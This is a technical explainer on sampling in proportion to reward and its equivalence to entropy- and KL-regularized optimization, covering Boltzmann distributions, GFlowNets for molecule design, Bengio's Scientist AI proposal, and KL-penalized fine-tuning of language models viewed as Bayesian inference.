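# Sampling in Proportion to Reward and Its Equivalence to Entropy-Regularized Optimization

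## What does it mean to sample in proportion to reward, and why would anyone do it?

Many computer systems make choices by giving every option a score. The familiar rule is to take the option with the highest score. Another rule, called proportional sampling, is to draw an option at random with probability proportional to its score, so that an option with twice the score is drawn twice as often. Evolutionary algorithms, which breed solutions to a problem over many generations, use this rule to decide which candidates reproduce, and R. Duncan Luce based a theory of choice on it in 1959. Since 2021, machine-learning researchers have trained neural networks to follow it when designing molecules and, more recently, when writing solutions to mathematics problems.

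Suppose each option $x$ has a positive score $R(x)$, called its reward, and let $Z$ be the sum of all the rewards. Proportional sampling draws $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$. If three options have rewards of 1, 3 and 6, then $Z$ is 10 and the probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%, whereas a method that maximizes reward always picks the third option.

If the rewards are right and only the average reward matters, the maximizer is better. It earns 6 per choice, while the sampler earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.6. The usual reasons for accepting the lower average start from doubt that the rewards are right.

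### Base distributions, entropy and temperature

Options often start with unequal probabilities. A language model, for instance, produces some sentences far more often than others before it receives any reward. The base distribution $b(x)$ holds these starting probabilities, and proportional sampling then draws $x$ with probability proportional to $b(x)R(x)$. If the three options have base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the products $b(x)R(x)$ are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. These add up to 2.1, so the new probabilities are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The middle option now comes up most often because the option with the highest reward had a low base probability.

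Entropy measures how random a rule $p$ is. It is the average of $-\log p(x)$, with each option weighted by its probability under $p$. With natural logarithms, an even draw among three options has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, the 10/30/60 draw has 0.90, and the maximizer has zero. KL divergence measures how far $p$ has moved from its starting point $b$. It is the average of $\log(p(x)/b(x))$, weighted the same way. It is zero when $p$ equals $b$ and grows as $p$ puts more probability on options that $b$ makes rare. If $b$ is even, the 10/30/60 draw has a KL divergence of 0.20 and the maximizer has 1.10. Entropy and KL divergence then always add up to the same number (here 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10), so a bonus for entropy has the same effect as a penalty on KL divergence.

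Physics supplies the general form. A Boltzmann distribution gives each option a probability proportional to

$$b(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(x)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $u(x)$ is the option's utility and $\lambda$ is the temperature. In physics $u$ is minus the energy of a state. Proportional sampling is the case in which $u(x) = \log R(x)$ and $\lambda = 1$, since the exponential undoes the logarithm. Changing the temperature amounts to raising the reward to the power $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1/2$, with an even base, the rewards 1, 3 and 6 turn into 1, 9 and 36, and the third option's share rises from 60% to 78%. At $\lambda = 2$ it drops to 47%. As $\lambda$ falls to zero the sampler becomes a maximizer, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it goes back to the base distribution.

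Using the logarithm of the reward as the utility matters a good deal. If the utility is the reward itself, the three options have weights of exp(1), exp(3) and exp(6), and the third takes 95% of the probability. Papers in this field use both conventions. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models toward the base model's distribution multiplied by $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is the score from an automatic checker and $\beta$ is $1/\lambda$. If the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by $e^\beta$. In that setting, the model samples "in proportion to reward" only if "reward" means the positive reward $R = \exp(\beta r)$, not the checker's score $r$.

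### A thousand plans, one of them misjudged

Suppose a system has to choose among 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. Of these, 900 have a reward of 1 and 99 have a reward of 10. The last plan has a reward of 1,000, but only because of a scoring error. Carrying it out might achieve nothing or do damage. $Z$ is 900 + 990 + 1,000 = 2,890.

| Plans | Reward of each | Share under an even draw | Share under proportional sampling | Share under a maximizer |
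|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary plans | 1 | 90% | 31.1% | 0% |
| 99 good plans | 10 | 9.9% | 34.3% | 0% |
| 1 misjudged plan | 1,000 | 0.1% | 34.6% | 100% |

The sampler picks the misjudged plan about one time in three, a real improvement over the maximizer, which always picks it. But the bad score still makes the sampler 346 times as likely to pick that plan as an even draw would be.

This problem is hard to detect from the sampler's entropy. The sampler puts a third of its weight on a single misjudged plan, yet its entropy is 4.79, the same as that of an even draw among about 120 plans. The average score doesn't reveal the problem either. It is about 350 per draw, compared with 2.89 for an even draw, but 346 of those points come from the misjudged plan.

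How much harm the mistake does depends on what happens after the draw. Ten draws from the sampler include at least one of the 99 good plans about 98.5% of the time, and they include the misjudged plan almost as often. The maximizer picks the misjudged plan all ten times. The sampler's batch is far more useful if somebody can test all ten candidates before using any of them, but the variety in the other nine doesn't help if the system carries out the first plan it draws.

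### Varied candidates for an imperfect score

Drug discovery, where the testing does happen, was the original motive for training networks to sample this way. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to build an object piece by piece so that each finished object appears with probability $R(x)/Z$. They tried it on small molecules that bind to a particular protein, soluble epoxide hydrolase. Their reward came from a neural network that predicts the result of a docking simulation. The simulation is an inexpensive substitute for tests on cells, which are in turn a substitute for clinical trials.

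The score can go wrong at each of those steps. Moksh Jain explains in *GFlowNets and Scientific Discovery* that binding energy leaves out many of the factors that decide what a drug does in the body, so a molecule with the best possible binding energy may have no effect there. If the laboratory receives a varied batch of high-scoring molecules, it has a chance of finding one that works for reasons the score misses.

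In the main experiment, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues trained each method on up to a million molecules and compared the 1,000 best from each. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two molecules share all the structural features compared. The average similarity between pairs was 0.44 for the GFlowNet and 0.62 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that maximizes reward. MARS, which moves from molecule to molecule by random edits, averaged 0.59. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular skeletons with a predicted reward above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.

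That last gap, though striking, is weak evidence for sampling in proportion to reward. It mostly measures speed, because MARS aims at the same distribution and would reach it given enough time. The comparison with PPO bears more directly on the choice between sampling and maximizing. In a further test, the researchers ran the docking simulation on 200 new molecules per round and retrained the predictor on the results. The GFlowNet again did better than MARS and kept more variety, while PPO's training broke down. So the advantage held when the simulation, rather than the predictor, scored the molecules. The experiments used no measure more realistic than the simulation.

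The researchers also trained the GFlowNet on the fourth power of the reward, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/4. It produced more high-scoring molecules, as expected from the theory. Even in the application that motivated the method, users may want to lower the temperature to move partway from proportional sampling toward maximizing reward.

A maximizer could in principle keep several equally good options, since its objective scores them equally. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) explain why training tends to lose them anyway in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplified model, the push that training gives an option equals its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average). Of two equally good options, the more common one gets the bigger push, which widens the gap between them. This happens only if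 some worse option is present, because when all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. Dividing each reward by the option's current probability cancels the effect and makes $R(x)/Z$ a distribution that training leaves unchanged.

Researchers have also applied the rule to language models, again out of concern about lost variety. *FlowRL* (2025) reports average gains on mathematics benchmarks of 10.0% over GRPO, a widely used reward-maximizing method, and 5.1% over PPO. Liu and colleagues then extended the approach to models with up to 235 billion parameters. Because $Z$ can't be summed over all possible texts, FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate it. When Liu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random numbers, average accuracy went from 35.61% to 36.19%, so the estimate wasn't improving accuracy. They now estimate $Z$ roughly from the batch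 of answers the model has just written to the same problem.

These results support a somewhat different claim from the one about molecules. A program that passes its tests is usually decent, so variety helps mainly by preserving alternative lines of reasoning during training, and much less by guarding against an unreliable score. Training toward a proportional distribution also doesn't guarantee reaching it. On a small grid with several equally good corners, Sinha and colleagues found that FlowRL put most of its probability on one corner, as GRPO did.

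### Doubt about theories

The other motive is safety, and its main advocate is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the molecule paper. Bengio's *AI Scientists* (2023) proposes a neural network that has no goals and only generates theories about the world, drawing each one according to its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the theory's prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the theory is true. This is proportional sampling with the prior as the base distribution $b$ and the likelihood as the reward $R$.

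Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and only the second predicts that a certain action will cause serious harm. A system that commits to the most probable theory estimates the risk at zero, while one that averages over all three, weighted by probability, estimates it at 30%, and a cautious operator would then cancel the action.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues that the usual training methods behave like the first system. Both reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood, which looks for the theory that makes the data most probable, tend to settle on one explanation and ignore others that fit equally well, because their objectives don't require them to do otherwise. Bengio worries most that the network will assign almost no probability to a plausible theory. It will then hardly ever sample that theory,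 so sampling alone will not reveal the error.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare maximum likelihood to reward maximization, which can settle on any one of several good solutions, and the Bayesian approach to methods that look for all the ways to get a high reward. They name GFlowNets as one tool for approximating the posterior in Scientist AI, their proposed system for explaining the world without acting in it, but acknowledge that researchers have so far tried such tools only on short theories in narrow domains. In the latest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rely more on a different condition, that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

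The safety motive for proportional sampling applies to theories but does not automatically apply to plans. When a system averages over theories, a 30% share for the one that predicts harm is a useful warning. But if the system draws a single plan and carries it out, a misjudged plan with a 34.6% share gives it about a one-in-three chance of doing the wrong thing.

Sampling in proportion to reward can also be seen as optimizing a different objective, which is a reason to doubt that it is a gentler alternative to optimizing. The distribution $R(x)/Z$ maximizes the average of $\log R(x)$ plus the entropy. For the three options with rewards of 1, 3 and 6, the sampler scores 2.30 on that objective and the maximizer scores 1.79. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work by Tiapkin and colleagues to show that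 a GFlowNet's target also solves a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning problem, in which a system maximizes reward plus the randomness of its choices. The equivalence holds once the reward is corrected for the number of ways to build each object.

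## Why is proportional sampling the optimum of a regularized objective?

For any rewards, proportional sampling achieves a higher sum of average log reward and entropy than any other sampling rule. The proof takes a few lines and also gives the exact amount by which each other rule falls short.

### The identity, line by line

Take a finite list of options, a base distribution $b$ that gives each of them some probability, a utility $u(x)$ and a temperature $\lambda$ above zero. Score any rule $p$ by

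$$J(p) = E_p[u(x)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|b),$$

where $E_p$ is the average when $p$ does the drawing. The candidate for the best rule is the Boltzmann distribution

$$p^*(x) = \frac{b(x)\exp(u(x)/\lambda)}{Z_b}, \qquad Z_b = \sum_x b(x)\exp(u(x)/\lambda).$$

The trick is to solve this definition for the utility. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$u(x) = \lambda\log\frac{p^*(x)}{b(x)} + \lambda\log Z_b.$$

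So, apart from a constant, the utility of an option is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of its density ratio $p^*(x)/b(x)$, the factor by which $p^*$ multiplies its base probability. Now put this expression into $J$ and write out the KL term:

$$\begin{aligned}
J(p) &= \lambda\log Z_b + \lambda E_p\!\left[\log\frac{p^*(x)}{b(x)}\right] - \lambda E_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}\right]\\
&= \lambda\log Z_b - \lambda E_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}\right]\\
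&= \lambda\log Z_b - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The two logarithms of $b$ cancel, and $p$ now appears only in the last term. All that remains is to check that a KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number $t$, $\log t \le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t = p^*(x)/p(x)$ and averaging under $p$ gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^*) \le \sum_{x:\,p(x)>0} p(x)\left(\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)}-1\right) \le 0,$$

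and both sides reach zero only if $p$ and $p^*$ agree on every option. Hence $p^*$ is the unique optimum, its score is $\lambda\log Z_b$, and any other rule falls short by exactly $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^*)$.

With $u=\log R$ and $\lambda=1$, $p^*$ becomes the proportional sampler $b(x)R(x)/Z_b$, where $Z_b$ is the average reward under the base distribution. If $b$ is uniform over $N$ options, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\|b)=\log N - H(p)$, where $H$ is the entropy. $J$ is then the average log reward plus $H(p)$, minus the constant $\log N$, and the optimum is $R(x)/Z$. Ignoring that constant, the best possible score for rewards of 1, 3 and 6 is $\log 10 = 2.30$. Always choosing the option with reward 6 scores $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ lower, because $p^*$ gives that option a probability of 0.6.

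A neural network often can't represent $p^*$ exactly. Maximizing $J$ then leads, at best, to the rule with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^*)$ among those the network can represent, and this divergence penalizes omissions only lightly. If a rule drops options whose total share under $p^*$ is $s$ and keeps the rest in proportion, $J$ falls by only $-\lambda\log(1-s)$. At $\lambda=1$, leaving out a tenth of the target distribution lowers $J$ by 0.105, so a rule can score nearly perfectly and still lose a noticeable amount of variety.

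The proof needs care when a reward or base probability is zero. An option with zero reward has a log reward of minus infinity and gets no probability, but the proof still holds as long as some other option has a positive reward. An option with zero base probability also gets no probability, however large its reward.

For infinite lists, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) requires a finite $Z_b$ for the formula for the best score, and guarantees that $p^*$ attains that score if the average size of the utility under $p^*$ is also finite. The second condition can fail even when $Z_b$ is finite. Suppose a system picks a positive whole number $n$ with base probability $2^{-n}$ and reward $2^n/n^2$. The products $b(n)R(n)$ are $1/n^2$, which add up to about 1.645, so proportional sampling is well defined. But its average log reward and its KL divergence are both infinite, so $J$ is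 undefined for it. Rules that cut the list off at larger and larger numbers can still get arbitrarily close to the best score of log 1.645.

### Checking the thousand plans

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely plans, the log rewards are 0 for the 900 ordinary plans, 2.303 for the 99 good ones and 6.908 for the misjudged one, and the sampler's average log reward is 3.179. Compared with an even draw, the sampler multiplies the probability of each ordinary plan by 0.346, each good plan by 3.46 and the misjudged plan by 346. The average logarithm of these factors, weighted by the sampler's probabilities, is its KL divergence, 2.118. So $J = 3.179 - 2.118 = 1.061$, which equals log 2.89, in agreement with the identity.

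| Rule | Average log reward | KL from an even draw | $J$ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 3.18 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Proportional sampling without the misjudged plan | 1.21 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Even draw among all plans | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Maximizer | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Even draw among the 99 good plans | 2.30 | 2.31 | −0.01 | 1.07 |

The maximizer gets the highest log reward available, but the KL divergence penalty cancels all of it, so the maximizer scores lower on the regularized objective than drawing a plan without regard to reward.

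In the last row, $J$ rates sampling from the 99 good plans slightly below always picking the bad one, although an operator who knew about the scoring error would want a good plan. A rule that samples proportionally within a group of plans scores $\log(R/1000)$, where $R$ is the group's total reward. $R$ is 990 for the good plans and 1,000 for the misjudged plan. The KL term limits how far a rule moves from the base distribution, but it does not depend on which rewards are wrong.

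Proportional sampling is also optimal when the KL divergence is limited instead of penalized. No rule with a KL divergence of at most 2.118 can average a log reward above the sampler's 3.179, because it would then have a higher $J$ than the sampler, which already has the highest possible. For the same reason, any rule that averages at least 3.179 must have a KL divergence of at least 2.118.

### Log reward and reward give different samplers

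Reinforcement learning usually puts the reward itself into the objective. In *Trust-PCL*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) study a training method that maximizes total reward minus a KL penalty. With a fixed number of steps and a deterministic environment, the optimum is the base distribution multiplied by the exponential of total reward over $\lambda$. They call the utility $u$ the reward, so anyone who puts a positive score $R$ straight into such a method at $\lambda=1$ will sample in proportion to $\exp(R)$.

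In the thousand-plan example, the misjudged plan now has a weight of $\exp(1000)$ and each good plan has a weight of $\exp(10)$, so the chance of drawing anything but the misjudged plan is about 1 in $10^{427}$. In practice this sampler is still a maximizer, even though its objective includes a KL penalty.

Raising the temperature doesn't turn the exponential sampler into the proportional one. At a temperature of about 159, the misjudged plan's share falls to 34.6%, the same as under proportional sampling. But a good plan is then only 6% more likely than an ordinary one, whereas proportional sampling would make it ten times as likely. Changing the temperature can make the two samplers match only if $\log R$ is a straight-line function of $R$ across the options. This is always true when there are only two reward values, such as pass or fail from an automatic checker, so the samplers then differ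 only in temperature.

The two conventions also require different properties of the scores. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves proportional sampling unchanged, because it adds the same constant to every log reward, but it makes the distribution proportional to $\exp(R)$ much sharper. Adding 100 to every reward leaves that distribution unchanged, but it turns rewards of 1, 3 and 6 into 101, 103 and 106, which proportional sampling draws with nearly equal probability. Proportional sampling therefore needs scores with meaningful ratios. A docking score or a human rating on a seven-point scale may not have them until it is transformed, and the choice of transformation changes the sampling distribution.

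The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. Suppose the utility is $R$ instead of $\log R$, and the penalty is $\frac{c}{2}\sum_x p(x)^2/b(x)$ instead of KL divergence. Setting the derivative equal to the same constant $\mu$ for every option gives $p(x)=b(x)(R(x)-\mu)/c$. If $c$ equals the average reward under $b$, then $\mu$ is zero and the optimum is again $b(x)R(x)/Z_b$. So log reward is the right utility for objectives with a KL or entropy term, but a different penalty can give the same sampler with a different utility.

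### Bayes' rule as an optimum

Since drawing theories from a Bayesian posterior is proportional sampling, with the prior as $b$ and the likelihood as $R$, the identity covers it without adjustment. Write $P(D|\theta)$ for the likelihood of a theory $\theta$ on the data $D$. Then $Z_b$ is $P(D)$, the overall probability of the data, and the identity at $\lambda=1$ becomes

$$E_p[\log P(D|\theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(p\|\text{prior}) = \log P(D) - \mathrm{KL}(p\|\text{posterior}).$$

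Statisticians call the left side the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it can never exceed the logarithm of $P(D)$, which they call the evidence. The formula is useful because $P(D)$ is a sum over every theory, which is usually far too long to compute, while the left side needs only theories drawn from $p$. In variational inference, a researcher picks a manageable family of distributions and adjusts $p$ within it to raise the ELBO. Each increase reduces the distance from $p$ to the posterior by the same amount, so the researcher doesn't need to compute the posterior.

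Suppose three theories have priors of 50%, 30% and 20% and assign the data probabilities of 2%, 10% and 30%. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, which sum to 0.10, so the posteriors are 10%, 30% and 60%. The posterior has an ELBO of log 0.10, or −2.30. Putting all the probability on the third theory, which is both the most probable and the best fit to the data, gives a lower ELBO of log 0.06, or −2.81. Maximum likelihood leaves out the KL term, which explains Bengio's complaint that it tends to settle on one theory.

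### From Gibbs to decision theory

The result first appeared in physics. In 1902, J. Willard Gibbs proved that the Boltzmann distribution at a fixed temperature minimizes average energy minus temperature times entropy, a quantity now called free energy. If $u$ is the negative of the energy and the base is uniform, free energy equals $-J$ up to a constant. Gibbs added that any other function of a system's state could replace energy, so his result already covers arbitrary utilities. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) gives the modern abstract version and describes it as essentially Gibbs' principle.

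Probabilists know it as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, after a series of papers on random processes over long periods that began in 1975 and reached its fourth part with Donsker and Varadhan's *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. IV* (1983). In the notation used here, the formula is

$$\log E_b[e^{u}] = \sup_p\,\{E_p[u]-\mathrm{KL}(p\|b)\}.$$

Here sup means the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever some rule attains it. Conversely, the KL divergence is the least upper bound of $E_p[u]-\log E_b[e^u]$ over all utilities $u$.

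Emanuel Todorov brought the idea into control theory in 2006. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* describes a system that moves at random between states. A controller can change the probabilities of the next move, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the system's natural behavior. The best policy chooses each next state with probability proportional to its natural probability times $\exp(-v)$, where $v$ is the lowest expected cost from that state onward. Because this solution is explicit, the equation for $v$ can be solved without searching over actions, and an exponential transformation makes it linear.

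Two years later, Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* linked these problems to Bayesian inference. If the cost of being in a state is the negative log probability of an observation in that state, the controller's equations are the same as those for estimating a hidden state from a series of observations. The proof uses the same step as above, rewriting the objective as a constant plus a KL divergence from the optimum. Todorov also found that the link covers only some control problems, since many have costs that don't take this form. Although Bayesian inference can always be written as regularized optimization, not every optimization problem has a Bayesian counterpart.

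In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues set out to infer what people value from examples of what they do. Many distributions over sequences of decisions are consistent with the same examples, so they chose the one with the most entropy among those that match the average features of the observed behavior. This again makes a sequence's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Their method puts a constraint on the averages, whereas $J$ has a penalty. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later version of the model in penalty form, in which a person maximizes return plus an entropy bonus.

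Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret the KL term as a penalty for processing information. They assume that the penalty for narrowing a set of possibilities to a subset depends only on the subset's probability, rises as that probability falls, and adds up when the narrowing happens in stages. Only a multiple of $-\log$ probability meets these conditions. A decision-maker who maximizes expected utility minus this penalty chooses from a Boltzmann distribution. The best score, $\lambda\log Z_b$, is what economists call a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff worth as much as the choice itself. For the thousand plans with log reward as the utility, it is 6.91 as $\lambda\to0$, where processing carries no penalty, 1.06 at $\lambda=1$, and 0.23 as $\lambda\to\infty$, where the penalty rules out any processing.

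The axioms determine the form of the penalty, but a real search may not satisfy them. A computer can sort 1,000 scored plans and take the top one with very little computation, even though the KL divergence of that choice is 6.91. Ortega and Braun therefore give a reason for a particular kind of limited decision-maker to sample, but not for every kind.

### Fine-tuning a language model as Bayesian inference

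Developers often make language models more helpful and less offensive by first training a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer. They then train the language model to maximize the reward model's score $r(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$. By the identity, the optimum is $\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)/Z$, where $\beta$ is the temperature. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue from this that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about the method.

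Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, or a handful of texts if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a flawed reward. Better exploration wouldn't prevent the collapse, since a perfect search would still end at the top text. A perfect reward wouldn't either, because the policy would still produce only the best text, and nobody wants a model that writes the same text every time.

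Their Bayesian version starts with a yes-or-no event, such as whether a text is inoffensive. If $r(x)$ is the log probability of "yes" for text $x$, then at $\beta=1$ the optimum is exactly the original model conditioned on "yes". If two texts are equally likely under the original model, and one is inoffensive with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, the optimum samples them in a ratio of three to one. This is proportional sampling, with the probability of "yes" as the reward $R$. The construction requires $r$ to be at most zero, a mild restriction because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the optimum unchanged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the result the same way, with the original model as the prior and the reward as a log likelihood.

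One advantage of this view is that a developer can first decide what distribution the model should have and then pick a method for approximating it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target is the original model's distribution with every text that contains a curse removed and the rest kept in their original relative proportions. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one, which need different fixes.

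In the boldest part of their argument, Korbak and colleagues use a double dissociation, a form of reasoning from neuropsychology. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty makes language models degenerate. Generative distributional control, which brings a model closer to a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to reinforcement learning with the penalty. From this they conclude that the penalized method works because it brings the model closer to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

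That conclusion goes a little too far. The success of such methods shows that a model can learn preferences without maximizing an expected reward, but not that the reward plays no role, because the target already contains the preferences that a reward would express. We can't use the identity to choose between the two descriptions, because both give every policy the same score up to a constant.

Both descriptions are still unnatural in some way. Writing the penalized objective as a plain expected reward requires including $-\beta\log\pi_\theta(x)$ in the reward, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The reward for a text then changes whenever the model does, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow for. In the Bayesian description, developers choose $\beta$ for the results it gives, whereas an ordinary likelihood comes from a theory of how the data arose. Setting $\beta$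 to 0.1 has the same effect as counting one piece of evidence ten times.

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward rises during training roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view did not explain this, but the identity partly does. Suppose the scores of the original model's texts are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving to the optimum at temperature $\beta$ raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This matches the observed relationship if training passes close to the optimum for one temperature after another, but nothing guarantees that it does.

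Real training runs may also stop well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from the original. A model stopped this way may be as far from the original as the Boltzmann distribution is, yet assign different probabilities. The identity then gives how far the model falls short of the optimum, but not which probabilities it assigns.

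*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result again for whole episodes of an AI agent's behavior and credits Korbak and colleagues, whose proof treats a text as a single choice even though a language model writes it one word fragment at a time. This simplification is harmless for text, because the model writes it in only one order, left to right. It is not harmless for a molecule that a network can assemble in many orders.

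## Does the equivalence survive when objects are built step by step?

The equivalence with regularized optimization still holds when a GFlowNet builds each object piece by piece, but the proof for a single choice doesn't apply directly. For most kinds of object, the equivalence requires a change to the reward, a requirement that researchers missed for about two years.

Each partial object is a state $s$, and an arrow runs from $s$ to $s'$ wherever adding a single piece to $s$ gives $s'$. Building an object means following a path of arrows from the empty state $s_0$ to a finished object $x$. If the builder never removes a piece, no path can return to a state it has left, so the graph is acyclic. If, also, no state has more than one arrow leading into it, the graph is a tree. Writing text from left to right gives a tree, but building molecules usually doesn't.

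### Soft values on a tree

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a policy $\pi(s'|s)$ gives the probability of each next step. Each step earns a reward $r(s,s')$, and each choice earns a bonus of $\lambda$ times its entropy. Let $V(s)$ be the best achievable average total of rewards and bonuses from $s$ onward, and let $Q(s,s')$ be the best total if the next step leads to $s'$, leaving out the bonus for the choice at $s$ itself. When every step has a certain outcome and later rewards count in full, these quantities satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

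$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,s') &= r(s,s') + V(s'),\\
V(s) &= \lambda\log\sum_{s'}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,s')}{\lambda}\right),\\
\pi^*(s'|s) &= \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,s')-V(s)}{\lambda}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

These equations follow from the result for a single choice. At state $s$, the options are the possible next steps, each with utility $Q(s,s')$. The Boltzmann distribution is the best way to choose among them, and its score is the logarithm in the second line. We can therefore solve the whole problem by starting from the finished objects and working backward. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the logarithm becomes a maximum over next steps, which gives the ordinary Bellman equations of reinforcement learning.

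Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the only reward is $\log R(x)$, received when $x$ is finished. On a tree, $\exp V(s)$ is the sum of $R(x)$ over all finished objects that can still be reached from $s$. For example, let objects A, B and C have $R$ values of 1, 3 and 6, and let the first step lead either to A or to a partial object that can become B or C. The partial object has a value of $\log 9$ and the start has a value of $\log 10$. The policy moves to the partial object with probability 9/10 and from there to B with probability 3/9. The 9s cancel, so B is sampled with probability 3/10, its share of the total $R$. The same cancellation happens along any path in any tree, so each object $x$ is sampled with probability $R(x)/Z$.

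### Extra paths act as extra reward

When several paths lead to the same object, the soft Bellman equations count it once per path. Deleu and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph. A builder can go from $s_0$ to $s_1$ or $s_2$. It can then finish $x_3$ or $x_4$ from $s_1$, and $x_4$ or $x_5$ from $s_2$. If all three objects have a reward of 1, $\exp V$ is 2 at both middle states and 4 at the start, although the rewards add up to only 3. The policy takes each of the four complete paths with probability 1/4. Two of them end at $x_4$, so it gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

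In general, the optimal policy takes each complete path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward divided by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$ and a final reward of $\log R(x)$, every path to $x$ has weight $R(x)$. If $n(x)$ paths lead to $x$, the policy samples $x$ in proportion to $n(x)R(x)$, as Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved in 2021. They warned that this bias toward objects with more paths can grow exponentially with path length, so a sampler would heavily favor large molecules. Suppose an object consists of distinct pieces that can be added in any order. Five pieces allow 120 orders and ten pieces allow 3,628,800, so a ten-piece object would appear 30,240 times as often as a five-piece object with the same reward.

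The bias comes from the entropy bonus. The bonuses for the separate choices add up to the entropy of the whole path, which is the entropy of the finished object plus the average entropy of the path once the object is known. A policy can therefore gain up to $\log n(x)$ by varying the order in which it builds the same object, which raises the total from $\log R(x)$ to as much as $\log(n(x)R(x))$. Plain entropy regularization makes the base distribution uniform over paths, so the base probability of an object is proportional to the number of ways to build it, which few users would choose on purpose.

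The bias disappears when every object has the same number of paths. Deleu and colleagues give the example of assigning values to a fixed set of variables in any order. With $n$ variables, every complete assignment has $n!$ paths, and normalizing the probabilities cancels this common factor.

### Flows

The original solution was to replace soft values with flows. Picture water running through the graph from $s_0$ to the finished objects, with an amount $F(s\to s')$ along each arrow and a total of $F(s)$ through each state. The flow into every intermediate state equals the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished object $x$ equals $R(x)$. The amount leaving $s_0$ must then be $Z$. The forward policy sends the builder along each arrow in proportion to its flow, and the backward policy gives the share of the flow into $s'$ that came from $s$:

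$$P_F(s'|s)=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)}, \qquad P_B(s|s')=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s')}.$$

A builder that follows $P_F$ passes through each state $s$ with probability $F(s)/Z$. This is true at the start. If it is true for every state with an arrow into $s'$, then the probability of reaching $s'$ is the sum of $\frac{F(s)}{Z} \cdot \frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)}$ over those states, which is $F(s')/Z$. A finished object $x$ therefore appears with probability $R(x)/Z$, however many paths lead to it.

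One way to construct a flow is to choose a backward policy, set the flow into each object to its reward, and work back toward the start with $F(s\to s')=P_B(s|s')F(s')$. To prove that a flow always exists on an acyclic graph, Deleu (2025), in *Generative Flow Networks*, splits the flow through each state equally among the arrows into it. The equal split is arbitrary, since other backward policies produce other flows but the same distribution over objects.

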